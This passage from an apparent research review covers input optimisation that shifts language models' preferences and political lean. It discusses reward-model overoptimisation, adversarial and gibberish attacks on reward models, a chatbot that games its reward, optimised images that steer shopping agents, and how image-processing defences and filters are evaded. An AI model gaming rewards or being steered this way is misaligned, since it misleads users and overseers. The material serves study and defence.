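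The argument is strong because optimisers often raise a score without affecting anything else. Tam, for example, moved a partisan probe score by several times the gap between the parties while the Instruct model's text stayed balanced. A search that used only single-letter choices could easily have produced an image that won every comparison without changing the model's ratings, replies or actions. It didn't, so the choices share some cause with the other measures.

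How much the measures share is less clear. They aren't fully independent, since the model picks which experience made it happier in the standard choice question and rates how happy an experience made it in the rating question. An input that affects how a model answers one question about happiness will probably affect how it answers another.

Self-reports and choices can move together without having a single cause. Across 42 models, the average correlation between them was 0.47, which leaves about 78% of the variation in one measure unexplained by the other. Suppose an optimiser finds an input four standard deviations above average on choices. If the ordinary linear relationship still holds that far out, the expected self-report is 4 × 0.47 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations above average. A moderate correlation is therefore enough to produce a large rise in both. The euphorics show that the relationship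 held under strong optimisation of one measure, but they don't show that both measures reflect the same underlying thing.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) studied simpler decisions and found that models' reported feelings can differ from their choices. It asked ten models how they felt about winning and losing sums of money, and had them make decisions about money. When the models rated outcomes one at a time, their reported feelings treated gains and losses asymmetrically, but their choices mostly didn't. Once the amounts of money were known, reported feelings also didn't robustly improve predictions of the models' choices. Money may be a special case, because a model can compare two sums without referring to feelings. Still, if both measures reflected a single construct, they should have agreed more closely.

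Williams accepts that models have internal states that respond systematically to what they read, but disputes what those states are. (A fellowship at the centre that ran the study supported Williams's work.) The paper covers the evidence for functional pleasure and pain in general. Its main argument doesn't discuss the euphorics, but the alternatives it proposes apply directly to them.

One alternative is a plain preference, since a model could rank an input highly and choose it repeatedly without being in any state that works like pleasure, just as people can want something strongly, get it and feel little. Another is a value judgement. A person can judge that a thousand deaths are worse than ten without feeling anything at that moment, and a model could rate a picture of a laughing baby as good in the same way. Williams suggests that something similar might explain how models use the tool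 for ending conversations, because a model that has learned which topics are inappropriate might both leave those conversations and describe them as sad. The utility scores fit that suggestion fairly well. Safety training teaches models to reject jailbreaks, and jailbreak attempts score −1.63, lower than the −1.34 for conversations with a user in crisis.

The remaining alternative is that the model is role-playing. Asking a model which experience made it happier presupposes that it can be happy, and may prompt it to answer as a character who can. Jeff Sebo, who directs the Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy at New York University, told Gioino that even if AI systems have welfare, it is unclear whether they are expressing their own feelings or "playing a character", such as the helpful assistant they were trained to be. According to Gioino, the study's researchers also acknowledge that training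 may have taught models to sound grateful or distressed.

Pleasure normally makes an animal seek more of whatever caused it. Williams writes that the study tested only whether models leave bad conversations, never whether they seek out good ones, but the repeated-choice experiment with euphorics did test seeking. It doesn't settle the dispute, because a model that had a preference without feeling pleasure would be expected to behave the same way.

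The researchers' probes on 12 open models predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did (82.9% against 84.6%). Steering along the probes' directions to see whether behaviour changed would have been a more decisive test, but they didn't do this. Williams proposes doing it with the conversation held fixed, to see whether the model then ends the conversation. Williams also describes later work by Gilg and colleagues that did steer along a preference direction. This changed which tasks Gemma-3-27B chose but had no effect in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. Removing the direction left natural choices almost unchanged. The direction therefore seems to be part of the mechanism in Gemma but perhaps not in Qwen.

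A researcher could test euphorics further by showing a model its euphoric image and asking how happy the picture would make somebody else. If that rating rose as much as the model's rating of its own happiness, a judgement about the picture would explain the result better than a state of the model. The researcher could also show the image and then ask about an unrelated, ambiguous event, because people and animals in a good mood tend to read ambiguous signals favourably. Williams notes that none of the main studies looked for this bias in language models.

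In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) take a middle position. They think such states are worth attributing to models when the attribution passes certain tests, such as agreement between several measures and success in predicting behaviour outside the setting that produced the state. The euphorics do reasonably well on the first test, and the compliance result is some early evidence on the second. In the paper's experiment, repeatedly rejecting Gemma 3 27B's answers raised several indicators of frustration and made the model more likely to break rules. But the paper's definition of welfare also depends on how well a model represents itself as doing relative to its goals. A noisy image doesn't clearly advance any goal, so under this definition a euphoric might change a model's apparent mood without improving its functional welfare.

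### Liking an input and leaning because of it

The engineering result is the same whether the optimised quantity is pleasure, preference, judgement or a character's script. Inputs optimised only on A-or-B choices also changed ratings, free text and actions, with no measured loss of ability. Lan and colleagues found that images optimised on full written answers also changed forced choices. The two studies suggest that an optimised input can affect behaviour well beyond the format used to score it, and anyone who optimises towards a measured lean should look for such effects.

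The step from euphorics to political lean is larger than it first appears, however. A euphoric is an input that the model likes. An input that amplifies a lean has to change how the model chooses between two *other* things while the input is present. Let μ_a(x) and μ_b(x) be the model's mean utilities for policies a and b when input x is in its context, with spreads of 0.6 and 0.8. Without x, let the means be 0.5 and 0, so the model picks a 69% of the time:

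| Effect of the input | μ_a | μ_b | Model picks a |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 69% |
| Raises both utilities by 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 69% |
| Triples both utilities | 1.5 | 0 | 93% |

In the second row, the model approves more of everything and would sound happier, but it leans no further towards a. Only the third row amplifies the preference between the policies. Higher self-reports and more positive text can't distinguish these rows, because the model approves more of at least one option in both cases. A direct test would refit the model's utilities with a euphoric in the context, then compare the gaps between options, excluding the euphoric, with those from the original fit.

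A search could also aim at those gaps from the start. Researchers would ask the unchanged model about many pairs of policies, label the preferred policy in each pair a and the other b, and maximise the average of log P(a ≻ b | x). Because the baseline answers set the direction of each push, this would amplify every existing preference at once. A model that leans left on taxes and right on crime would move further left on taxes and further right on crime, and its average lean might not change. To amplify an overall lean, the researchers would have to keep only the pairs on which the model's choice matches that lean.

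The utilities needed to optimise an input towards a model's political lean are available in principle, because Mazeika and colleagues included political values in their analysis. They also reduced a model's political bias by retraining it to match the preferences of a citizen assembly, and the effects carried over to new scenarios. That experiment changed the model's weights and pushed against its existing lean. An experiment that kept the weights fixed and optimised an input to push the model further along its lean would also need to test on held-out scenarios, and to count the pairs of options on which the model's choice changed.

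## When the score keeps rising but the lean does not

A lean score is only a proxy for a model's lean, and gradient ascent raises the score. Overoptimisation means continuing to raise the score after the lean has stopped rising with it.

In an invented example, an optimiser changes an input by an amount x. The lean score is x and the true lean is x − x²/4, with both measured from the unchanged model:

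| Change in the input, x | Lean score | True lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | −3 |

Up to x = 2, optimising the input increases the model's actual lean in the chosen direction. After that, each step reduces it. At x = 4 the lean is back to where it was before the optimisation began, and at x = 6 it is three units lower.

This can't be detected from the score alone, because its gradient is 1 everywhere, while the gradient of the lean, 1 − x/2, reaches zero at x = 2 and then turns negative. A researcher who tested only small changes, with x below 0.5, would think the score was excellent, because it differs from the lean by less than 0.07 in that range.

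### Why ascent finds these regions

The score is S(x) = L(x) + e(x), where L is the true lean and e is the error. Its gradient is ∇L + ∇e, so gradient ascent increases the error as readily as the lean. Fitting the score to examples keeps e small on similar inputs but does not constrain it elsewhere. An optimiser looks for inputs that score higher than any example, and most of those are unlike the examples. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) describes this as the key difficulty in optimising a learned model.

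Political probes are learned from examples, so the argument applies to them directly. An answer's log-likelihood comes from the model's own probabilities, so it has no fitting error. It can still rise when the lean does not, because a few chosen answers are only a small part of how a model responds to politics.

### Designs that only look good

Engineers met this problem when they used gradient ascent to design things. They train a network on past designs and their measured performance, then change a design to raise the network's prediction. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, compared plain ascent with a more cautious version on seven tasks. Each method proposed 128 designs, which the researchers then scored with the task's own evaluation. The table gives the median result for the four tasks with continuous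 inputs:

| Task | Best design in the data | Plain ascent | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of the Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| Body of the D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Controller of the Hopper robot | 1.0 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |

On the robot tasks, the typical design from plain ascent was far worse than one the researchers already had. On the superconductor task, the typical design was better than the existing one, so ascent on a learned score doesn't always fail. Plain ascent could also do well when someone picked the right number of steps by hand, but its designs soon got worse if it ran past that point.

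The conservative version changes how the network learns. During training, it takes 50 gradient steps from known designs to see where ascent would go, then lowers the predictions there. The training loss is

½ E_data[(f(x) − y)²] + α (E_found[f(x)] − E_data[f(x)])

The first term fits the predictions f(x) to the measured values y. The second lowers predictions for the designs that ascent found and raises them for the designs in the data. If α is too small, the errors remain, and if it is too large, the search can't move away from the data. The final search also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly where training has lowered the network's predictions.

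With this training, the best of the 128 designs beat the best design in the data on all seven tasks. On the robot tasks, the typical design was also much better than plain ascent's, though for the Hopper robot it was still well below the best known design. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) criticises such methods for defining the unreliable region ad hoc, with no guarantee of covering all of it. A different search could find errors that the training never corrected.

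A similar fix for a political probe would be to run the ascent, rate the model's replies to the resulting inputs, and retrain the probe on those ratings.

### How far a reward model can be pushed

A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers use its score to train chatbots. The answer is the reward model's input, so searching for high-scoring answers is a form of input optimisation.

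Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the search gets stronger. Human ratings were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights took the place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" models. A chatbot then wrote n answers to each prompt, the proxy picked its favourite, and the gold model scored that answer. As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell, following

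R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the picked answers and the chatbot's ordinary ones. For the best of n answers, that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The invented example uses this formula with α = 1 and β = ¼, so the gold score would peak when the proxy picks the best of about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted later results up to n = 60,000.

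Random error alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise follow bell curves with the same variance, then the gold score rises on average by half as much as the proxy and never drops. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to answers unlike the training data. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop improving beyond some length.

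Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. A penalty for moving away from the original chatbot acted like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the training data. With M comparisons and a divergence budget K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

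√(min(log M, K))

Once K passes about log M, further optimisation brings little real gain and risks overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M using a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. √(log M) fitted the results barely better than log M (for the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2% of the variation against 99.0%), but M and √M fitted much worse. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%, so more data makes a learned score safer to optimise, but very slowly.

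### Searching for the worst errors

Recent studies have searched for inputs that a reward model overrates. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, searched with gradients, as input optimisation does. They tested process reward models, which rate each step of a mathematical solution, on flawed solutions to competition problems. For Skywork's 1.5-billion-weight model, they optimised 100 tokens to add after eight such solutions, which raised the average score from 0.237 to 0.954. The same tokens raised the score of flawed solutions to eight new problems from 0.305 to 0.924, though the mathematics was as wrong as before. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore".

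The method hardly worked on Skywork's 7-billion-weight model (0.320 to 0.377) and failed on Qwen's (0.287 to 0.245). But Qwen's model was still vulnerable to another kind of search. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a small chatbot with Qwen's scores as the reward, the chatbot soon scored a perfect 1.0 with 0% accuracy. It had learned to reply with one sentence promising to solve the problem step by step, which contained no mistake for the reward model to find.

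In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked a reward model using only its scores, not its gradients. They trained a language model to write high-scoring answers, but swapped its tokens for others according to a fixed random scheme, so the reward model received gibberish. The reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of such models. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of +17.48 and the optimised gibberish +43.78. All 800 gibberish answers scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

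The errors can be less obvious. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write answers that one reward model rated highly and a second rated poorly. They targeted three leading reward models. In 79% to 100% of the attacks, the target gave the higher score to the answer that people judged to be the worse of two. One target rewarded answers that only repeated the prompt, and another rewarded answers without punctuation. The attack stopped working after they added about 1,000 of the bad answers to the training data and repeated the process once.

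All these scores measure quality, not political lean. The closest political case is Tam's partisan probe, whose score changed a lot while the Instruct model's text stayed balanced.

### Side effects

An input can also shift the lean as intended but change another attribute, such as accuracy. Let g₁ be the input gradient of the lean score and g₂ the input gradient of the other attribute. A small step ηg₁ changes the other attribute by about η g₁ · g₂, which is zero only if the gradients are at right angles.

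Suppose the lean score has gradient g₁ = (3, 4) and the other attribute has gradient g₂ = (4, 3). A step along g₁ with η = 0.1 raises the lean score by 2.5 and the other attribute by 2.4. To keep the other attribute unchanged, an optimiser can subtract the part of g₁ that lies along g₂, which leaves (−0.84, 1.12). A step of the same length in that direction raises the lean score by only 0.7, so avoiding the side effect reduces the gain by 72%. This method works only for side effects that someone has measured.

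Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, used gradients to find side effects that people don't expect. Their method, called TED, works in four steps:

1. Ask the model for, say, an enthusiastic article, and keep the result.
2. Remove "enthusiastic" from the prompt and compute how the embedding of the prompt's first token should change to make that same article more likely.
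3. Average this gradient over 100 prompts, and repeat for other words.
4. Look for pairs of words whose gradients are nearly parallel although people expect the words to have different effects.

For Llama 3 8B, "nearly parallel" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. Three people judged each pair, and a pair counted only if all three agreed. Jones and colleagues then tested whether the side effects appeared in the model's writing by having GPT-4 compare texts written with and without the steering word.

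When Llama 3 was asked for an enthusiastic text, GPT-4 rated the result as less honest than the plain version 97% of the time, counting even slight differences. One enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope presented water vapour on Mars as a mind-boggling new finding and a possible sign of life. Enthusiasm and dishonesty are one of the most striking pairs. On average, the predicted side effect appeared 79.7% of the time for pairs that TED picked, and 48.1% of the time for pairs picked using only people's expectations, so the gradients helped predict what the words would do.

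Promoting a political value can have side effects. When Mistral 7B edited its answers to promote the "value of freedom", they became more manipulative 85% of the time. Optimising an input for an apparently neutral attribute, such as truthfulness, may also shift a model's political lean unintentionally. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) describes reward models trained on truthfulness datasets with explicitly political content removed. In 11 of 12 cases, the models still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones.

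### Telling a real shift from an exploited score

The most informative check is a second measure of the lean that the optimiser never used. If it moves too, the result isn't just an error in the first score. The Center for AI Safety's euphorics were optimised using only the model's choices, but they also changed its self-reports and actions, so they passed this kind of check. Political instruments can give different results even for an unchanged model, so researchers should choose the second measure before they see the results. They should also apply it at several points in the run. In the invented example, someone who measured the lean only at x = 4 would conclude that the input had no effect and miss the peak at x = 2.

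Two measures can share a weakness, especially if both are networks trained on similar data. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between two reward models was almost unrelated to the quality of ordinary answers (a correlation of −0.05) but strongly related to the quality of adversarial ones (−0.70). A large disagreement is therefore a good warning sign, but agreement is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

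Testing on unseen questions rules out an input that works only on the questions used to optimise it, but an input that exploits a flaw in the score can still pass. Tiwari and colleagues' 100 tokens worked almost as well on new problems because the reward model made the same mistake on those too.

Human readers can catch errors that a score and an AI judge have in common. On one of Bukharin and colleagues' targets, people judged 83% of the attacks successful, while Llama 405B recognised only 24%. But AI judges may be reliable on ordinary text. In the TED study, GPT-4 agreed with unanimous human annotators 97% of the time. For a political lean, the readers should come from both sides and not know which answers came from the optimised input.

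Checks on coherence and accuracy show whether the model has stopped working properly and whether a new slant depends on false claims. They also need to cover relevance and refusals, because the chatbot that exploited Qwen's score wrote a coherent sentence with no errors. If the lean moves on every measure but accuracy falls, the shift is real and the loss of accuracy is a side effect.

Rephrasing the answers tests whether a judge is responding to style. Tiwari and colleagues tried this on a chatbot trained with scores from the small Skywork model. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing the solutions lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style. Accuracy on the training problems never rose above about 4%, so the rest of the gain may not reflect better mathematics.

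A random perturbation of equal size tests whether the model is just fragile. For an image, each pixel value moves up or down at random by the same ε, and for text, the same number of random tokens replaces the optimised ones. If the lean moves just as far, the optimisation contributed little. In Zhang, Huo and colleagues' experiment, random tokens scored −3.42, so the high scores came from the search and not from a tendency to score any nonsense highly. But the optimised text was still nonsense, so passing this check doesn't make a score trustworthy. A stricter comparison uses an input optimised equally hard for something unrelated, such as mentioning gardens. If that input also moves the lean, the cause is probably the disturbance that any optimised input creates, and not the political target.

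## Whether the effect carries over to other models and survives defences

An optimised image that shifts a model's answers in an experiment may have no effect when the question, photograph or model changes, so researchers have to test each change separately. So far, the effects have usually carried over to new questions and sometimes to new images, but much less reliably to other models.

### New questions

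Both main image studies tested their images on questions that the optimiser hadn't used. Seip and Hein ran a similar check on shopping agents, using four rewordings of the user's request. No model's rate of picking the altered product changed by more than 1.1 percentage points on average.

Changing the agent's own instructions sometimes mattered more. The researchers had optimised the pictures for agents that write out their reasoning before acting. When Qwen3-VL had to act without this step, its selection rate fell from 93.3% to 80.8%, still about four times the rate for clean pictures.

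All of these requests asked the agent to choose a product. The political equivalent is rewording a question about rent control, which is an easier test than changing the topic from rent control to immigration.

### New images

A perturbation made for one photograph may not fit another. Adding 16 brightness levels to a pixel at 250 raises it by only five, because 255 is the maximum. Lan and colleagues therefore made patterns that replace pixels instead of adding to them, either a square patch in one corner or a border around the picture. Both are easy to see at the sizes used in the main test. On LLaVA, the patch covers a quarter of the model's input and the border about 44%.

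They optimised each pattern on 50 or 60 pictures of one subject, then tested it on the same number of new pictures. The aim was to make the model criticise what it saw. The table gives the share of forced choices that went to the critical answer:

| Model and subject | Clean image | Written instruction | Patch | Border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, landscapes | 28.3% | 46.7% | 45.0% | 53.3% |
| LLaVA, food | 34.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% | 58.0% |
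| LLaVA, people | 18.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 58.0% |
| Llama, landscapes | 23.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama, food | 12.0% | 100.0% | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama, people | 22.0% | 96.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |

The patterns clearly work on new pictures, but it is less certain that they reverse LLaVA's preference. Its 53.3% for landscapes is 32 answers out of 60, which is indistinguishable from an even split. LLaVA's open replies changed far more, with their average rating for landscapes rising from 1.10 to 4.18 out of 5 when the patch was present. The model therefore wrote harsh descriptions while still picking the favourable option slightly more than half the time.

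A much smaller patch can be enough. A patch covering 16 of LLaVA's 576 input squares, under 3% of the input, raised the average landscape rating to 3.90. A patch covering four squares had no effect (1.02).

Lan and colleagues tested landscape patterns on landscapes and food patterns on food. Their results don't show whether one border could slant answers about any picture, or whether a border could make answers lean politically.

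### Other models

Zhang and colleagues optimised images on the 13-billion-weight version of MiniGPT-4 and showed them to five other models. They measured the tone of the answers, not their politics. Each cell gives the share of answers with the intended tone, first for clean images and then for optimised ones:

| Model tested | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna 7B) | 15% → 32% | 12% → 43% | 73% → 86% |
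| MiniGPT-4 (Llama-2 7B) | 26% → 44% | 5% → 35% | 69% → 86% |
| LLaVA (Llama-2 13B) | 13% → 47% | 3% → 12% | 84% → 59% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna 13B) | 11% → 31% | 26% → 42% | 63% → 88% |
| GPT-4o | 28% → 23% | 5% → 6% | 67% → 83% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the images can work even if their maker doesn't know which model will process them. The results support this for the four open models, where 11 of the 12 shares rose, but not for GPT-4o.

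Even the open-model results are probably too favourable, because each figure for an optimised image is the best of ten saved versions. In four of the six comparisons for LLaVA and InstructBLIP, images optimised on another model did better than images optimised on the model being tested. For example, InstructBLIP gave 42% negative answers with images optimised on another model and 18% with its own. Picking the best of ten probably explains part of this advantage.

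Images optimised for neutral answers made LLaVA less neutral, so perhaps almost any heavily altered image changes its tone. If so, optimising for positive answers caused only part of the rise in those answers from 13% to 47%.

GPT-4o's share of neutral answers rose from 67% to 83%. This looks like amplification of its usual tone, but noise in a picture might make any model's description blander. Ruling that out would require a comparison with random noise of the same size.

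In Seip and Hein's study, the effect depended on how closely the models were related. On three fine-tuned versions of the models they had attacked, selection rates stayed within 2.6 points of the original. On a fourth, Cosmos-Reason2, the rate fell from 94.4% to 57.8% for agents that wrote out their reasoning and from 80.8% to 35.0% for agents that didn't. Clean pictures were selected about 20% of the time. A single picture optimised on three open models at once also worked on all three, but with selection rates 5 to 24 points lower.

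Selection rates on two commercial models, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, stayed within a few points of those for clean pictures. Both are small models from earlier generations, so the result may not hold for larger or newer ones. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that the Center for AI Safety's euphoric images also had little or no effect on other models, but it gives no figures.

Other kinds of optimised image do work on commercial models. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues used them to mislead GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 about what a picture showed. Promptfoo's *Universal VLLM Visual Bypass*, an entry in a vulnerability database, describes images optimised on several open models that also worked on versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Changing what a model appears to see may carry over more easily than changing its opinion, because different models have to recognise the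 same objects but needn't represent opinions in the same way.

### Why some changes carry over and others don't

Text that gets one language model to break its safety rules often works on others, but two studies found that images designed to do the same mostly don't. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that this is because changes to data that all models share can carry over, while changes to a model's internal representation generally can't unless the two models' representations are aligned.

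Their proof uses two networks that give every input the same score but store information differently. Suppose the first computes its score from two activations with weights (2, 1). Adding (0.2, 0.1) to the activations raises the score by 0.5. The second network stores the same information with its axes rotated by 90 degrees, so its weights are (1, −2). The same addition leaves its score unchanged, because 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. A change to the input would change both scores by the same amount, because the networks compute the same function.

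With a random rotation in H dimensions, the effect on the second network averages zero and is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Its typical size is 1/√H of the effect on the first network, which is 1/64, or about 1.6%, for LLaVA-1.5's embeddings (H = 4,096).

In experiments, soft prompts optimised on one language model mostly had no effect on others, even when the embeddings had the same length. Text optimised on two vision-language models had success rates from 0% to 100% on other models, and worked better on models built on the same language model.

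But pixels are also shared data, so by the proof alone, optimised images should carry over to other models. Gupta and colleagues add that an image acts on the language model more like a direct change to its activations, because each model converts pixels into embeddings in its own way. This explanation fits Seip and Hein's results, since light fine-tuning probably leaves most of a model's representation intact. It fits less well with the large rise in LLaVA's positive answers, since LLaVA has a different language model from the MiniGPT-4 version used for the optimisation.

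If the same explanation applies to political lean, optimised wording should carry over to other models better than optimised images, and soft prompts should hardly carry over at all. This is only a prediction, because Gupta and colleagues measured harmful replies rather than political lean in their language-model experiments.

### Changing the image before the model sees it

Optimised images often rely on fine detail, so a defence can remove some of that detail before the model sees the picture. Suppose the optimiser changed four neighbouring pixels by +16, −16, −16 and +16 levels. Halving the picture's width and height roughly averages the four, which cancels the change. A change of +16 to all four would survive. JPEG compression also discards fine variation, and random noise can mask it.

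Lan and colleagues tried all three on LLaVA. The table gives the share of critical choices for the optimised city photograph and for the landscape patterns:

| Processing | City photograph | Patch | Border |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 45.0% | 53.3% |
| Light JPEG compression | 48.2% | 40.0% | 41.7% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 29.6% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Reduced to half size | 31.5% | 36.7% | 38.3% |
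| Enlarged | 61.1% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| Weaker noise | 42.6% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Stronger noise | 20.4% | 38.3% | 35.0% |
| Clean picture, for comparison | 18.5% | 28.3% | 28.3% |

The stronger noise, with a standard deviation of 40 brightness levels, removed nearly all of the effect from the city photograph. That standard deviation was 2.5 times the largest change the optimiser could make. For the patch, noise of 100 levels left 10 of the original 16.7 points, though one answer changes the result by 1.7 points in that test. A patch replaces the pixels, so its pattern can have much more contrast than a faint perturbation.

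Zhang and colleagues ran similar tests on MiniGPT-4, where clean images got 18% positive answers and optimised ones 44%. JPEG compression and DiffPure, which uses an image generator to rebuild the picture without the perturbation, each brought this down to 23%. The researchers write that noise worked about as well, but they report positive answers rising to 66% and negative ones falling only from 33% to 32%. Unless those figures are misprints, noise failed as a defence in this test.

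Strong processing also removes detail that the user may need, such as the small print on a label or the figures on a chart. Lan and colleagues illustrate the damage with example pictures, but measuring how many more ordinary questions the model gets wrong after processing would be more useful. DiffPure may also need retraining for pictures unlike those its generator learned from.

All the low figures above come from images made without the defence in mind. When Zhang and colleagues tested images designed to withstand processing, 52% of answers were still positive after JPEG compression and 25% after DiffPure, though those images were visibly altered. Seip and Hein also recovered much of the effect they had lost to compression once they optimised with it in mind. Testing a defence on fixed images therefore doesn't show how well it works against an attacker who knows about it. Croce and Hein's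 retests of defended classifiers showed how much worse a defence can do against such an attacker.

### Making the model harder to push

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute for a large model. Zhang and colleagues note that robust training can lower accuracy even on simple image tasks. For political questions without a correct answer, developers would need a variant such as TRADES. The protection would probably still be partial, as it was for hypocritical examples.

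Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee. The software makes many noisy copies of a picture, asks the model about each and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of copies on which the model picks A. If a perturbation has an L2 length of ℓ, the new share must lie between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ℓ/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ℓ/σ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ. The upper limit restricts amplification and the lower one reversal. With p = 60%, σ = 0.25 and ℓ = 0.1, the share must stay between 44% and 74%.

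The perturbations are too large for these limits to be useful. Moving every value in LLaVA's 336 × 336 picture by 16/255 gives an L2 length ℓ of about 36.5. With σ = 0.25, ℓ/σ is 146, and the limits are practically 0% and 100%. Lan and colleagues also point out that such methods assume a fixed set of possible outputs. Written replies are rarely identical, so the software would have to combine ratings of the replies instead.

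Seip and Hein tried a much easier defence, changing the agent's written instructions. Telling the agent which sources of instructions to prioritise reduced how often it chose the altered product by 0.2 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Asking it to reconsider its choice reduced this by 0.2 to 26.7 points, but agents still chose the altered product 62% to 94% of the time. One likely reason these changes didn't help more is that the altered picture contains no written instruction for the agent to reject.

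### Checking the answers

Harm filters look for things like threats, abuse or dangerous instructions. A polite paragraph about a city's crowds and light pollution contains none of these, nor does a sober case for lower taxes. Lan and colleagues therefore expect such filters to miss slanted answers, although they didn't test one. Seip and Hein make the same point about shopping, since buying a product is what the user asked for.

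A political-slant classifier that checks one reply at a time can't detect the shift an optimised input causes, because the shift shows only across many answers. Suppose the input raises a model's share of left-wing answers from 60% to 75%. Any single left-wing answer is then only 1.25 times as likely with the altered input as with the clean one, so it gives almost no evidence that the input was altered. A filter that blocked every slanted answer would also block most of the model's ordinary ones.

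Another approach is to compare a picture with a slightly altered copy of itself. Zhang and colleagues compared their embeddings, using edits such as blurring, mirroring and compression. An ordinary picture should stay similar to its edited copies, while an optimised one may change more. The average similarities were:

| Model | Ordinary picture and its copies | Optimised picture and its copies |
|---|---|---|
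| MiniGPT-4 | 0.860 | 0.605 |
| LLaVA | 0.452 | 0.396 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.496 | 0.310 |

The check looks promising for MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP but not for LLaVA, where the ranges overlap. With colour changes, LLaVA's optimised pictures were more similar to their copies than the ordinary pictures were to theirs (0.407 against 0.337).

Comparing answers before and after compression might work better for political lean, because it measures the effect directly. In Lan and colleagues' test, the optimised city picture produced critical choices 74.1% of the time before strong compression and 29.6% after it. A gap that large would be suspicious if compression barely affects answers about ordinary pictures. An auditor with access to the logits could compare margins instead, which would also catch a strengthened lean. But an image designed to survive compression would leave a smaller gap.

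### Who could do this

The hardware is easy to obtain. Zhang and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours on one 48-gigabyte graphics card to optimise and test an image for MiniGPT-4, and about one hour for InstructBLIP. LLaVA took about 1.5 hours on two cards. Lan and colleagues also used a single card for each model. If a border works on new pictures, someone can add it to as many as they want without repeating the optimisation.

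The need for access to a model's weights is a much greater obstacle. All of these images came from white-box optimisation, and the tests on GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite give little reason to expect the same control over a closed model. Open-weight models are more exposed because anyone can optimise an image on a downloaded copy and check that it works before publishing it. Products built on the same model may inherit the weakness, as the fine-tuned shopping agents did. A company that hosts a model can process every incoming image as a defence, but people who run a model on their own computers have to set this up themselves.

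Someone who controls a chatbot has much less need for optimised inputs, because a sentence in the system prompt may be enough. On Llama, a written instruction produced at least as many critical choices as the border did for all three subjects. Optimised images matter mainly when an outsider can supply a picture but can't change the instructions, as with a seller's product photograph or an image in a news story.
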